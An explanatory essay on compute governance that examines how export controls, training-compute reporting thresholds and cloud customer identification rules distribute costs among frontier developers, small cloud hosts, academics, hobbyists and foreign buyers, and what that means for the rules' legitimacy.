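# Who bears the costs of compute governance, and does that matter for its legitimacy?

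## What is compute governance, and what kinds of cost does it create?

Compute governance is the control or monitoring of artificial intelligence through the chips and data centres it needs. Governments practise it when they block shipments of processors to China, require developers to report very large training runs, or ask cloud companies to identify their customers. Most of these rules target a few giant firms or a rival state, but some of the cost can fall on small labs, university groups, hobbyists, or countries on good terms with the United States. Critics call that unfair. If they are right, the rules may be less justified than they look, or they may lose support, which is a different problem.

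"Compute" means the processing power that trains or runs AI systems, and the chips that supply it. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. For chips, US regulators use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or 15,840. The formula includes bit length because chips process shorter numbers faster, so a chip would otherwise have a higher TPP just for working less precisely. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives a limit of 12 million TPP for a US rule of November 2026. That is equivalent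 to roughly 760 H100s.

FLOP can also be converted into money. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the classic statement of the case for compute governance, does this for GPT-4 in a footnote. If H100s run at 30 per cent of their top speed and rent for $5.60 an hour, training GPT-4 would take nearly 19 million chip-hours and cost about $100 million, which a developer would only spend deliberately.

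### Why governments regulate chips

The technical inputs to AI are data, algorithms and compute, which skilled people combine. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and governments cannot recall them once they are published. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI or at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, base their argument on this difference. Governments can detect chips in bulk, since 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. They can also count chips, and can withhold them because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Very few firms control the supply, so a regulator can put pressure on three companies instead of policing thousands. ASML in the Netherlands is the only producer of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced factories depend on, TSMC in Taiwan makes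 the large majority of top AI chips, and Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs when the paper came out.

In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) write that governments can monitor compute to learn who is building what, steer it towards some projects and away from others, or use it to enforce rules. They also acknowledge that this approach has limits, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, and a specialised model may need little to begin with. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train.

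Sastry and colleagues responded to worries about cost by proposing to keep the rules narrow. They estimated that data-centre AI chips were under 1 per cent of all high-end chips made in 2022, and that no consumer, university lab or start-up would be working at the scale of the American thresholds. If every rule were that narrow, small players would have little to complain about. But this argument supports reporting thresholds better than export controls, because a licence requirement can apply to modest orders as well as large ones.

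### The four instruments

A reporting rule is a duty to tell a government about large training runs, models or computing clusters. The best-known one came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to notify the government of any run above a compute threshold (an amount of training compute or chip capacity above which a rule applies) and share the results of their safety tests. Before that, officials had usually learned about a new model when the public did. President Trump ended the federal duty in January 2025 when he revoked the order, and he signed a new one, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The European Union's AI Act, however, is in force and puts extra duties on the developers of models above a threshold lower than Biden's.

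Most AI developers own no large data centre and rent computing power instead, mainly from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so a government that knows where the chips are still does not know who is using them. Customer identification rules require cloud providers to find out, much as banks must check who opens an account. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to require this for foreign customers who rent very large amounts of compute, and the department proposed a rule but did not finalise it. The checks that bind companies in late 2026 come from export law. A firm needs a licence to supply chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing significant compute to companies with a Chinese parent. Morrison Foerster advised its clients that, in practice, this means reviewing how they vet customers.

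Export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad, are the heaviest of the instruments in force. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most powerful AI chips, and the machines for making them, out of China, but it has changed how strict they are several times. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted the world into three tiers of access, but was never enforced. In January 2026, the law firm Baker McKenzie reported, officials stopped presuming that they would refuse licences for chips like Nvidia's H200 and began to judge applications from China case by case. The November 2026 chip rule tightened the controls again, covering remote access to chips and adding licence requirements for five more countries. The controls also apply to Chinese companies' purchases for sites abroad. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's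 Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reminded exporters that a firm headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it plans to use them.

Mechanisms built into chips are still only proposals in American law. Sastry and colleagues described several, which they called highly speculative. A chip might be unable to connect to more than a set number of others, which would make it useless for very large training runs. It might carry a digital licence that a regulator renews remotely, and slow down or stop when the licence lapses. It might start a job only after several parties have approved it. The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, is more modest. It would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are, through inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips themselves.

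People disagree about whether the toughest version would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates untested and possibly infeasible. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The bill's name is a little misleading, because the Commerce Department could satisfy it without changing a single chip. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the March 2026 committee text, which counts periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism". Choosing audits over chip changes would affect who bears the burden, since an audit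 takes up the data centre owner's time, while new firmware is initially the chipmaker's expense.

The act is one of three chip bills, not yet law, that senators may attach to the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures, according to a Politico story quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

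### Safety and rivalry

These instruments serve two purposes that people often conflate. Biden's reporting duty was mostly about AI safety. The reasoning was that models trained with the most compute tend to be the most capable, so a government should hear about them before something goes wrong. The chip controls stem from rivalry with China. BIS (2026) said the November 2026 rule was meant to stop anyone from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, meaning countries that are neither imposing a control nor targeted by it. The announcement focuses on national security and does not mention AI safety. Beijing also sees the controls as part of this rivalry. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) reported Beijing's protest when the three bills entered the defence package in July 2026, and described the move as a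 new escalation in the technology rivalry.

In practice, the purposes are hard to separate. According to Sastry and colleagues, the customer checks in Biden's order began as a way to close a loophole in the export controls, so an order about safe AI contained a tool for competing with China. France's AI Commission complained that the order's provisions helped in "reinforcing American dominance" by slowing AI development abroad. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) treats this complaint as a sign of protectionism to come.

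A grievance against compute rules made for one purpose is often not a logical reason to oppose rules made for another. A Malaysian data-centre owner who loses Chinese customers to an export rule has no reason, on that ground, to object to a law that makes Californian developers report their training runs. But people do not always separate the two, and governments have some excuse for not doing so when the same country runs both kinds of rule and the same chips are at stake. In 2024, Bernabei and two fellow Harvard law students expected countries with young AI industries, such as France, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Singapore, to hesitate before joining a worldwide regime under American leadership, even one meant for safety. Their forecast was reasonable, but it needs checking against what governments have done since.

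### What the rules cost, and who pays

The most obvious cost is paperwork. Exporters apply for licences, cloud companies check customers, and developers file reports. Under the January 2026 policy, an American company that wants to sell H200s to China has to certify that there is enough supply at home, have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, and have safeguards on who will use them, including remotely. Compliance can also mean changing the data centres themselves. The November 2026 rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share workloads, and Morrison Foerster told operators with several sites to consider walling off the machines that serve Chinese-owned customers.

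Compute governance can also deny or delay a buyer's access to chips. Export controls restrict sales based on who the buyer is, because governments can't reliably see how a chip is used once it has shipped. Sastry and colleagues accept that this blocks harmless uses, including scientific research, along with dangerous ones. Even a delay can set a lab back. When they wrote, the compute used to train notable models had been doubling about every six months, so a lab that waited half a year for its chips could find that frontier models were using twice as much compute.

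Higher prices are harder to trace. The supply of advanced chips responds slowly to demand, and even companies with billions to spend have waited months or years for large orders. A restriction can raise prices for people it doesn't cover, either because restricted buyers look for alternatives or because suppliers try to recover their compliance costs. It can also lower prices in the home market if chips that would have gone to China are sold there instead. The net effect has to be measured case by case.

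Loss of privacy is a cost that may never appear in anyone's accounts. A cloud provider that reports on its customers has to know more about them, and every additional office that holds the information could leak it. A leak could expose valuable secrets, such as details of a training run that only a few people inside the company know. With on-chip mechanisms, the worry is who gets access. Bernabei and colleagues cite the 2016 dispute in which the FBI demanded that Apple help it unlock a suspect's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break in before a court had heard the case, so it was never settled whether the government could have forced Apple to help. For ordinary cloud customers, the intrusion need not be large. Heim and colleagues propose checking only those who buy AI computing in bulk, and relying on information providers already have, such as the number of chips and the hours used.

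Sellers lose sales. When the US government tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China in April 2025, Nvidia announced a charge of $5.5 billion. Cloud companies in third countries can also lose business if their Chinese customers go elsewhere.

The last kind of cost, and the one most specific to countries, is dependence on a foreign government. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a government that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States could double its national cap on chips, to as many as 100,000 advanced GPUs. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented this as a way to build a community of shared values. For the other countries, it meant that the size of their AI industries would depend on American approval of their energy policies. The rule never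 took effect in practice, but a dependent country has to plan for the possibility that this power will be used against it, even if it never is.

Economists call the question of who ends up bearing a cost "incidence", and the answer can differ from who has the legal duty. The cost tends to fall on whoever finds it hardest to go elsewhere. Suppose a cloud company spends $1 million a year on checking its customers and rents out 10 million chip-hours. If it adds ten cents to the hourly price and keeps all its business, it has passed the whole cost on to its customers, and a university group that rents 50,000 hours has paid $5,000 towards a rule that places no duty on universities. If customers can easily switch to a rival that does no checks, the company's owners have to bear more of the cost themselves.

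### Legitimacy and fairness

Whether these costs matter for legitimacy depends on what the word means. An authority has normative legitimacy if it has the right to make and enforce a rule, and perceived legitimacy if people or governments believe it has that right. It can have either kind without the other, for example when people widely resent an authority that has the right to make the rule.

Fairness also has two senses here. Distributive fairness concerns how a rule divides benefits and burdens, while procedural fairness concerns how the decision was made, including whether those affected had a hearing. The November 2026 chip rule took effect the day it was published, and the public then had 60 days to comment. A company could object to that sequence even if the rule cost it nothing.

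A Brazilian firm that now has to wait for a licence to buy American chips bears a cost, whatever its managers think of the wait. They may find it unfair, or they may accept it as part of doing business with Americans. Even if they find it unfair, they may keep buying the chips, and their government may still co-operate with Washington. It therefore takes separate evidence to show that the delay cost the firm money, that its managers resent it, and that Brazil has withdrawn its support.

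## Who has to report, and what does reporting cost them?

Whether a reporting duty burdens small firms depends mostly on whether it has a threshold and where that threshold lies. The US Commerce Department proposed two rules in 2024 that illustrate this. One would have made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the department expected it to affect 15 companies at most. The other would have made cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. It had no minimum size, and the department thought it might apply to more than 1,800 firms. Neither proposal became a final rule, but officials had to estimate the cost of each, and their estimates give a good picture of who would pay.

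### What the thresholds mean in money

If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's top speed, and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Finishing it in 100 days would take nearly 29,000 chips. A run of 10²³ FLOP needs a thousandth of the chip-hours, and a single server with eight chips could finish it in about a year.

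| Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Rental cost | Where the threshold appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | $140 million | 2024 US reporting proposal; California; New York |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | $14 million | EU, models with "systemic risk" |
| 10²³ | 69,000 | $140,000 | EU, general-purpose models; Biden's order, biological models |

On these assumptions, GPT-4 would cost about $28 million to train. Sastry and colleagues calculated $100 million because they assumed a higher rent and a lower speed. Both figures cover only the final training run. A developer also pays for staff, data, experiments and failed attempts, so a lab that can afford a run at one of these thresholds has a budget well above the figure in the table.

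### The reporting rule

Commerce set out the reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) that September. Anyone in the United States who planned a training run above 10²⁶ operations in the next six months, or who was acquiring a computing cluster with a top speed above 10²⁰ operations a second, would have had to email the department every quarter. A cluster at that threshold has roughly 100,000 H100s, which would cost $1.75 billion a year to rent at $2 an hour each. The department would then have sent questions about security, safety tests and who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop.

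The Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours. In its other proposal, the department valued a lawyer's time at $157 an hour, including overheads. At that rate, if lawyers did all the work, each company would pay about $52,000 a year, less than 0.04 per cent of the cost of one training run at the threshold.

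The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) objected that 333 hours was a vast underestimate, but gave no figure of its own. Even at ten times that number, reporting would cost a company about $520,000, which is under 0.4 per cent of the cost of the run. CCIA had a stronger point about confidentiality. The department wanted some of the industry's most sensitive information, and a leak could cost a developer far more than the lawyers' time. CCIA asked for a safer channel than email and an explicit exemption from freedom of information requests.

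Commerce certified that the rule would have no significant impact on small firms, which allowed it to skip the detailed analysis that US law otherwise requires. This was reasonable, because a business in this sector officially counts as small only if its annual revenue is at most $47 million, about a third of what a training run at the reporting threshold costs. A start-up with little revenue and a lot of investors' money could count as small and still train a model that big, but it could easily afford the $52,000 cost of reporting.

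One exception was models trained mainly on biological sequence data, for which Biden's executive order had set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations. Commerce planned to cover these models in a separate survey. A small biotechnology company could afford a training run of that size. If the survey had also taken it 333 hours, reporting would have cost more than a third as much as the run. The estimate of 15 companies does not include these firms.

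### The customer identification rule

The identity checks began as a response to hacking, not to AI. Foreign attackers rent American servers and move on before investigators can identify them. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. President Biden's 2023 order added a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two requirements. Commerce was to announce a technical threshold for the AI part later. The identity checks applied to foreign customers of every American provider and reseller, however small.

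Commerce decided against exempting small firms, because a malicious customer of even a small provider might attack the wider network. It did allow a firm to adopt another provider's identification programme, or to apply for an exemption by showing that it already had good defences against abuse.

The Commerce Department did not know how many firms it was regulating. It identified about 25 cloud providers. For its upper estimate, it added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States because any of them might resell cloud services, though it thought most did not. About 99 per cent of these resellers were small businesses. The estimated total cost ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. This works out at about $14,000 for each firm expected to run a programme at the low end and $93,000 at the high end, so most of the range in the total comes from not knowing which firms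 were covered.

Commerce's paperwork estimate looks more precise than it is. Commerce estimated that 897 respondents would each spend 274 hours learning about the rule, then developing and implementing a programme. The 897 figure is the average of the low and high guesses in its cost tables. The 274 hours consist of 12 for reading the rule, 80 for designing the programme and about 182 for checking new customers, which is also the midpoint of a range. Only the first 92 hours are one-off, since the checks recur every year. Firms would also spend 91 hours a year on updates and certificates, and those with foreign resellers would spend another 184.

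A small cloud host that owns 100 H100s and rents them out 60 per cent of the time at $2 an hour would have revenue of about $1.05 million a year. At the department's hourly rates, 274 hours of work would cost it about $33,000, or 3 per cent of that revenue. For a frontier developer, the reporting rule would have cost less than 0.04 per cent as much as a single training run. The two percentages have different bases, but on the government's own numbers the burden on the small host is clearly much heavier.

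The host might well have paid more. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group whose members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses, reported one member's estimate that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work, and might spend more than $1 million, to set up the checks. That is nearly a year's revenue for the host in the example. But it is a single estimate from an opponent of the rule, so it deserves some scepticism. The coalition also cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review, against the $39 and 20 minutes that Commerce estimated. That comparison is not much more reliable, because banks have to look for money laundering as well as confirm who someone is.

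Still, the coalition was right that the official estimate had gaps. Commerce counted the hours of managers and lawyers but left out engineers, software and the outside services that many hosts would need to check identity documents. It assumed, without offering evidence, that each firm would have between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year to check. A web-hosting company with 20,000 new foreign customers a year would spend $780,000 on checks, even at $39 each. The coalition also complained that the definition of a cloud service was vague enough to include blogging platforms, which would have extended the rule to many more small companies.

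Some critics also doubted that the checks would work. ITIF, a technology think tank, agreed with the aim but thought the proposed solutions would be ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024). The coalition quoted a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which had concluded in 2023 that such checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers. If the committee was right, small hosts would have paid for checks that brought little security benefit.

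### What became of the two proposals

The reporting rule lost its basis when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The identity checks could in principle have survived, because they rested partly on Trump's own order of 2021, but AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, lists the rule that would require them, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, as proposed and not enacted.

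Export law brought back customer checks in a narrower form, first in a January 2026 rule that made them a condition of certain chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026), and then in the November 2026 chip rule. The November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP excludes the smallest hosts. Renting that much computing power in H100s would cost about $13 million a year, and a host with only 100 H100s can't reach the threshold unless it shares workloads with other data centres.

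Even so, a chip seller may well want assurances from small buyers as well as large ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that were already above the limit when the rule came out have only 90 days to get a licence if they want to keep serving the customers the rule covers, including Chinese-owned ones.

### Who the AI laws cover

The European Union's AI Act reaches much smaller developers than the American reporting proposal would have. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its developer must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic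 risk. Its developer must also notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Companies that modify someone else's model can also acquire these duties. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task) normally takes far less, so most people who adapt large models stay below this limit. The limit is easier to reach with small models. A third of 10²³ FLOP costs only about $46,000, and a company that spends more than that on adapting a model near the lower threshold may have to do the paperwork, though only for its own changes.

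The act calls for simpler ways for small firms to comply, and developers of free and open-source models don't have to produce technical documentation or provide information to other companies unless the model poses systemic risk. But a fixed amount of paperwork still costs a small developer relatively more. If it takes 100 hours of a manager's time, at the $118 an hour that Commerce used in its estimates, it adds more than 8 per cent to the cost of a training run at 10²³ FLOP, and less than 0.1 per cent at 10²⁵.

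California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is milder than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It requires all developers above a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to publish basic information when they release a model and to report serious safety incidents. Only those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, was amended to closely resemble California's law and uses the same compute and revenue limits for its main duties.

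These two state laws seem unlikely to be a heavy burden on the companies with the fullest duties. If a company just over the revenue limit hired ten people to work only on compliance, at $250,000 each, it would spend half a per cent of its revenue. A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue limit has fewer duties, and it has already funded a training run costing around $140 million.

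### Do thresholds spare small labs?

Sastry and colleagues expected that no start-up or university lab would be working at the scale of the American thresholds. They were right about direct reporting duties at 10²⁶ FLOP. A well-funded start-up might be covered at 10²⁵ FLOP, but if it spent the same 333 hours on reporting as a frontier developer, the cost would be only about 0.4 per cent of a $14 million run. Their claim is false at 10²³ FLOP, and it never applied to the identity checks, which had no threshold.

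Omaar, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned that compute thresholds could also burden open-source projects. This seems a minor problem at a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which a project could reach only with the backing of a very rich company or government. The concern makes more sense in Europe, where a $140,000 training run is enough for a project to be covered and the exemption for open models removes only part of the paperwork.

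Small labs can also pay for duties that the law places on someone else. If the host with 100 chips passed on its $33,000 in full, it would have to charge about six cents more per chip-hour, and a lab that trained a model of 10²³ FLOP there would pay an extra $4,400. But the host might be unable to raise its price, because a rival with 100,000 chips could spend $1 million on the same checks and recover it by charging a fifth of a cent more per chip-hour. The small host would have to absorb the cost or leave the business. If it left, its customers would still pay low prices but would have fewer companies to rent from, and might end up with the largest ones.

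The 2024 proposal would also have required foreign customers to give their names, addresses and payment details, and to identify anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of the company. For a start-up, that could mean disclosing an investor who would rather stay private. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected American customers to face checks too, because a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone. It also pointed out that cloud companies can't see what their customers are training, and asked Commerce to let them rely on customers' own statements. Even a lab far below the reporting threshold might therefore have had to certify that it didn't meet it. The paperwork for one account doesn't take long, but a small lab may rent from several providers and has no one whose job is to handle it.

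Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have had to run identification programmes. The official estimate includes the time American providers would spend explaining the rule to these resellers, but excludes the resellers' own costs because they would fall on foreign companies. It also leaves out any of those costs that resellers would pass on to small labs abroad.

A high threshold can also miss large companies. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the figure includes the later stages of training, which also count towards California's threshold. A commenter there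 replied that the statement was about "most" models, so the largest may still be above the threshold. Anthropic could therefore be a frontier developer under SB 53 because of one model, yet owe the state no release report on another that is nearly as capable.

Anthropic itself thinks it is a problem to rely only on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said this could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June 2026, the company has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently, and he considered that reasonable.

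An established company may have its own reasons to favour rules that newcomers would find harder to meet. But the proposal is for large developers. If California lowered its compute threshold to 10²⁵ and kept the revenue test, the fullest duties would still fall only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a start-up with a $14 million training run would have only the lighter duties. The state would learn about more of the large companies' models.

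## What do the rules cost academics and hobbyists, now and as AI gets cheaper?

Most academic AI researchers have only a few chips, so their training runs fall below all the general thresholds in the AI laws. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions and found that they typically had one to eight GPUs (the graphics processors that do most AI work) for days at a time. On the previous section's assumptions, four H100s running for 100 days perform about 1.4 × 10²² operations. That is about a seventh of the European Union's lower threshold and less than a seven-thousandth of California's. But export law can still affect universities and hobbyists, and future thresholds may be much lower.

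### How much compute academics have

In that survey, which ran in April 2024, 85 per cent of the academics had no budget for cloud computing, and 66 per cent rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. One said the wait for a GPU could be two or three days, and others had machines they couldn't connect to each other. Only a tenth had access to H100s. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming cards in a desktop computer, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100s.

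The survey's sample is small. The researchers recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, and people who were short of chips may have been keener to answer. The survey is still a standard reference. Allen and Taufer cited its figures in November 2026 in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, an article for the Computing Community Consortium.

A larger study found a similar number. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, surveyed 229 first authors, mostly academics, and collected 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, while the mean was 46 because a few projects used many more. But only about 17 per cent of papers disclosed their GPU count. In 46 per cent of the 140 cases where the researchers could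 compare a paper with its author's own account, the author had used more than the paper reported. The study also leaves out projects abandoned for lack of chips.

It is less clear how much the shortage harms research. An older survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that AI researchers were more likely to name talent than compute as the main limit on their projects. Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more compute tended to produce more-cited work, but richer institutions have other advantages. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a study of language-processing papers.

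The loss is probably greatest for people who want to train models from scratch. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that, with careful tuning, four A100s, the generation before the H100, could train a billion-parameter model in 18 days. Its developers had used 64 GPUs for three days. A model seven times as large would take the same four chips 170 days, which is longer than most academics can keep them.

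### Price, demand or regulation?

An American university needs no licence to buy AI chips for use at home, so export controls can't directly explain why American academics have so few. Their cost is a bigger reason. When the survey came out, a machine with four A100s cost $85,000. One with eight cost under $200,000 to buy, but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026) reports that the university was considering a new cluster about the size of its largest existing one, which has roughly 1,100 GPUs. That is about $23,000 per GPU, and few universities have $25 million to spend on chips.

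Grants have also become harder to win. According to Allen and Taufer, the US National Science Foundation made about 20 per cent fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year, and its success rate for applicants fell from 26 to 19 per cent. In the most recent year of data, research spending rose sharply at the best-funded computing departments but barely changed at the poorest. A faculty member in Bangladesh, quoted in *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026), said, "We don't have the funds to buy enough GPUs."

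Demand is rising even where governments pay for the machines. Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026) reports that Australia's supercomputers are overstretched, so academics are turning to private facilities that may not suit their work. Salmon's *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (2026) describes a survey which found that British academics get just under a third of their compute from national facilities. The consultants who ran the survey forecast that British demand for AI compute would grow about thirtyfold by 2031. Both countries are close American allies and can buy advanced chips without the licences required for China.

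Regulation may matter more elsewhere. A respondent in Oman told Khandelwal and colleagues that "finding GPUs in the Middle East is challenging". Six months earlier, the United States had begun to require licences for advanced chips going to Oman and most of its neighbours. The respondent didn't say whether licences were the problem, and the difficulty could also have come from high prices or a lack of local suppliers.

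Identity checks would add only 3 per cent to a $2 hourly rent, based on the six cents per chip-hour calculated earlier. Having to rent instead of buy more than triples the cost at the 2024 prices above. Price and demand therefore account for most of the shortage at universities in the United States and its closest allies. Export controls may affect world prices, but none of these surveys measures that effect.

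### How rules reach universities

American export law can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If a researcher in Ohio shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same room, the law treats this as an export to China. This is called a "deemed export", and it may require a licence. "Technology" here means information, such as an unpublished chip design, that is needed to develop, make or sometimes use a controlled item. The rule doesn't apply to foreigners who have permanent residence in the United States or protection as refugees.

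Most university work falls outside the rules because they exclude published information and the results of fundamental research, which means research that scientists intend to publish and are free to publish. A Chinese doctoral student who trains a model on a university's H100s uses the chips but doesn't receive the technology behind them. The Commerce Department also left deemed exports out of the new licence requirements when it introduced its advanced-chip controls in October 2022 and when it expanded them a year later.

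A company's confidential project is riskier, because the contract may forbid publication and older controls on semiconductor technology may then apply. The university has to check the nationality of everyone involved and may have to wait for a licence or keep a student off the project. Large universities employ export-control staff to handle this, but at a small college the work may fall to a professor.

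The best-documented cases come from outside compute governance. J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, let Chinese and Iranian graduate students work with restricted data from an Air Force project on drones. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received a four-year prison sentence. Prosecutors charged him under arms-export law, which is stricter than the rules on commercial chips, but his case gives universities a reason to be cautious about any export rule.

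Cautious organisations can also restrict researchers more than the law requires. In May 2019, the Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The IEEE, an engineering society that publishes many computing journals, then barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers. It lifted the ban within days, after the department clarified that the reviews could continue. By contrast, when Harbin Institute of Technology went on the list in 2020, it lost access to MATLAB, a standard program for scientific computing. This affected engineering students as well as the military research that Washington wanted to stop.

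The November 2026 chip rule could affect a university with a large cluster. If all 1,100 GPUs in Harvard's largest cluster were H100s, their total processing performance (TPP) would be about 17.4 million, well above the rule's limit of 12 million. But a university would have to look at the rule carefully only if it shared its machines with a Chinese-owned company. A Chinese student's coursework probably would not make the rule apply. The AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted most university purchases, because it let an ordinary buyer order up to roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs without a licence. The White House mentioned universities among the beneficiaries.

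Identity checks on rented chips would be more of a nuisance for hobbyists than for academics. Most academics in the 2024 survey had no cloud budget, and those who did might have rented through their university, in which case the provider would check the university. A hobbyist in India who rents one chip for ten hours spends about $20, but Commerce estimated in 2024 that checking that customer would cost the provider $39. A provider could easily decide that small foreign accounts aren't worth having, so the hobbyist might lose access even though no rule forbids the sale.

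### The gaming card that crossed the line

The RTX 4090 is a gaming graphics card that Nvidia launched in October 2022 for $1,599. It was also good at AI work, and in October 2023 the US government brought it under the expanded chip controls.

The 2023 rule exempted consumer chips, meaning those not designed or marketed for data centres, if their total processing performance (TPP) was below 4,800. Data-centre chips could need a licence at a TPP as low as 1,600 if they packed a lot of performance into a small area. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, which is 10 per cent over the consumer limit. The next card down, the RTX 4080, has a TPP of about 3,100 and was exempt. The rule also offered an exception for the few gaming chips over the limit if exporters notified the Commerce Department before shipping them to China.

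Nvidia chose to make a slower card for the Chinese market, the RTX 4090 D, which it announced at the end of December 2023. The card had 11 per cent fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700, and Nvidia said it was about 5 per cent slower in games. It launched at 12,999 yuan, the same as the original card, so Chinese gamers paid the same price for slightly less performance.

The weeks before the new card arrived were worse for buyers. Chinese sellers raised their prices within days of the announcement, in some listings to more than 20,000 yuan. Workshops in China moved the chips from gaming cards onto new boards with coolers suited to servers, which supports the American government's view that the cards had uses beyond games. In the United States, where the controls didn't restrict sales, many listings had passed $2,000 by late November. Demand from China, the AI boom and holiday shopping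 probably all contributed, but it's impossible to tell from the price rise alone how much each mattered.

Academics buy these cards too. The RTX 3090, the 4090's predecessor, was among the most popular GPUs in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, at $1,300 compared with $19,000 for an A100. A lab that built a desktop with four RTX 4090s during the price rise would have paid about $1,600 more than at the launch price. For a gamer in Shanghai, the lasting loss was 5 per cent of performance. Both losses are real but modest. The exemption worked for nearly all consumer cards, although the 4090 shows that a fixed limit can come to cover consumer cards as chips improve. Nvidia released another reduced card in 2025, the RTX 5090 D, which kept most of the original's gaming performance but cut its AI performance by more than a quarter.

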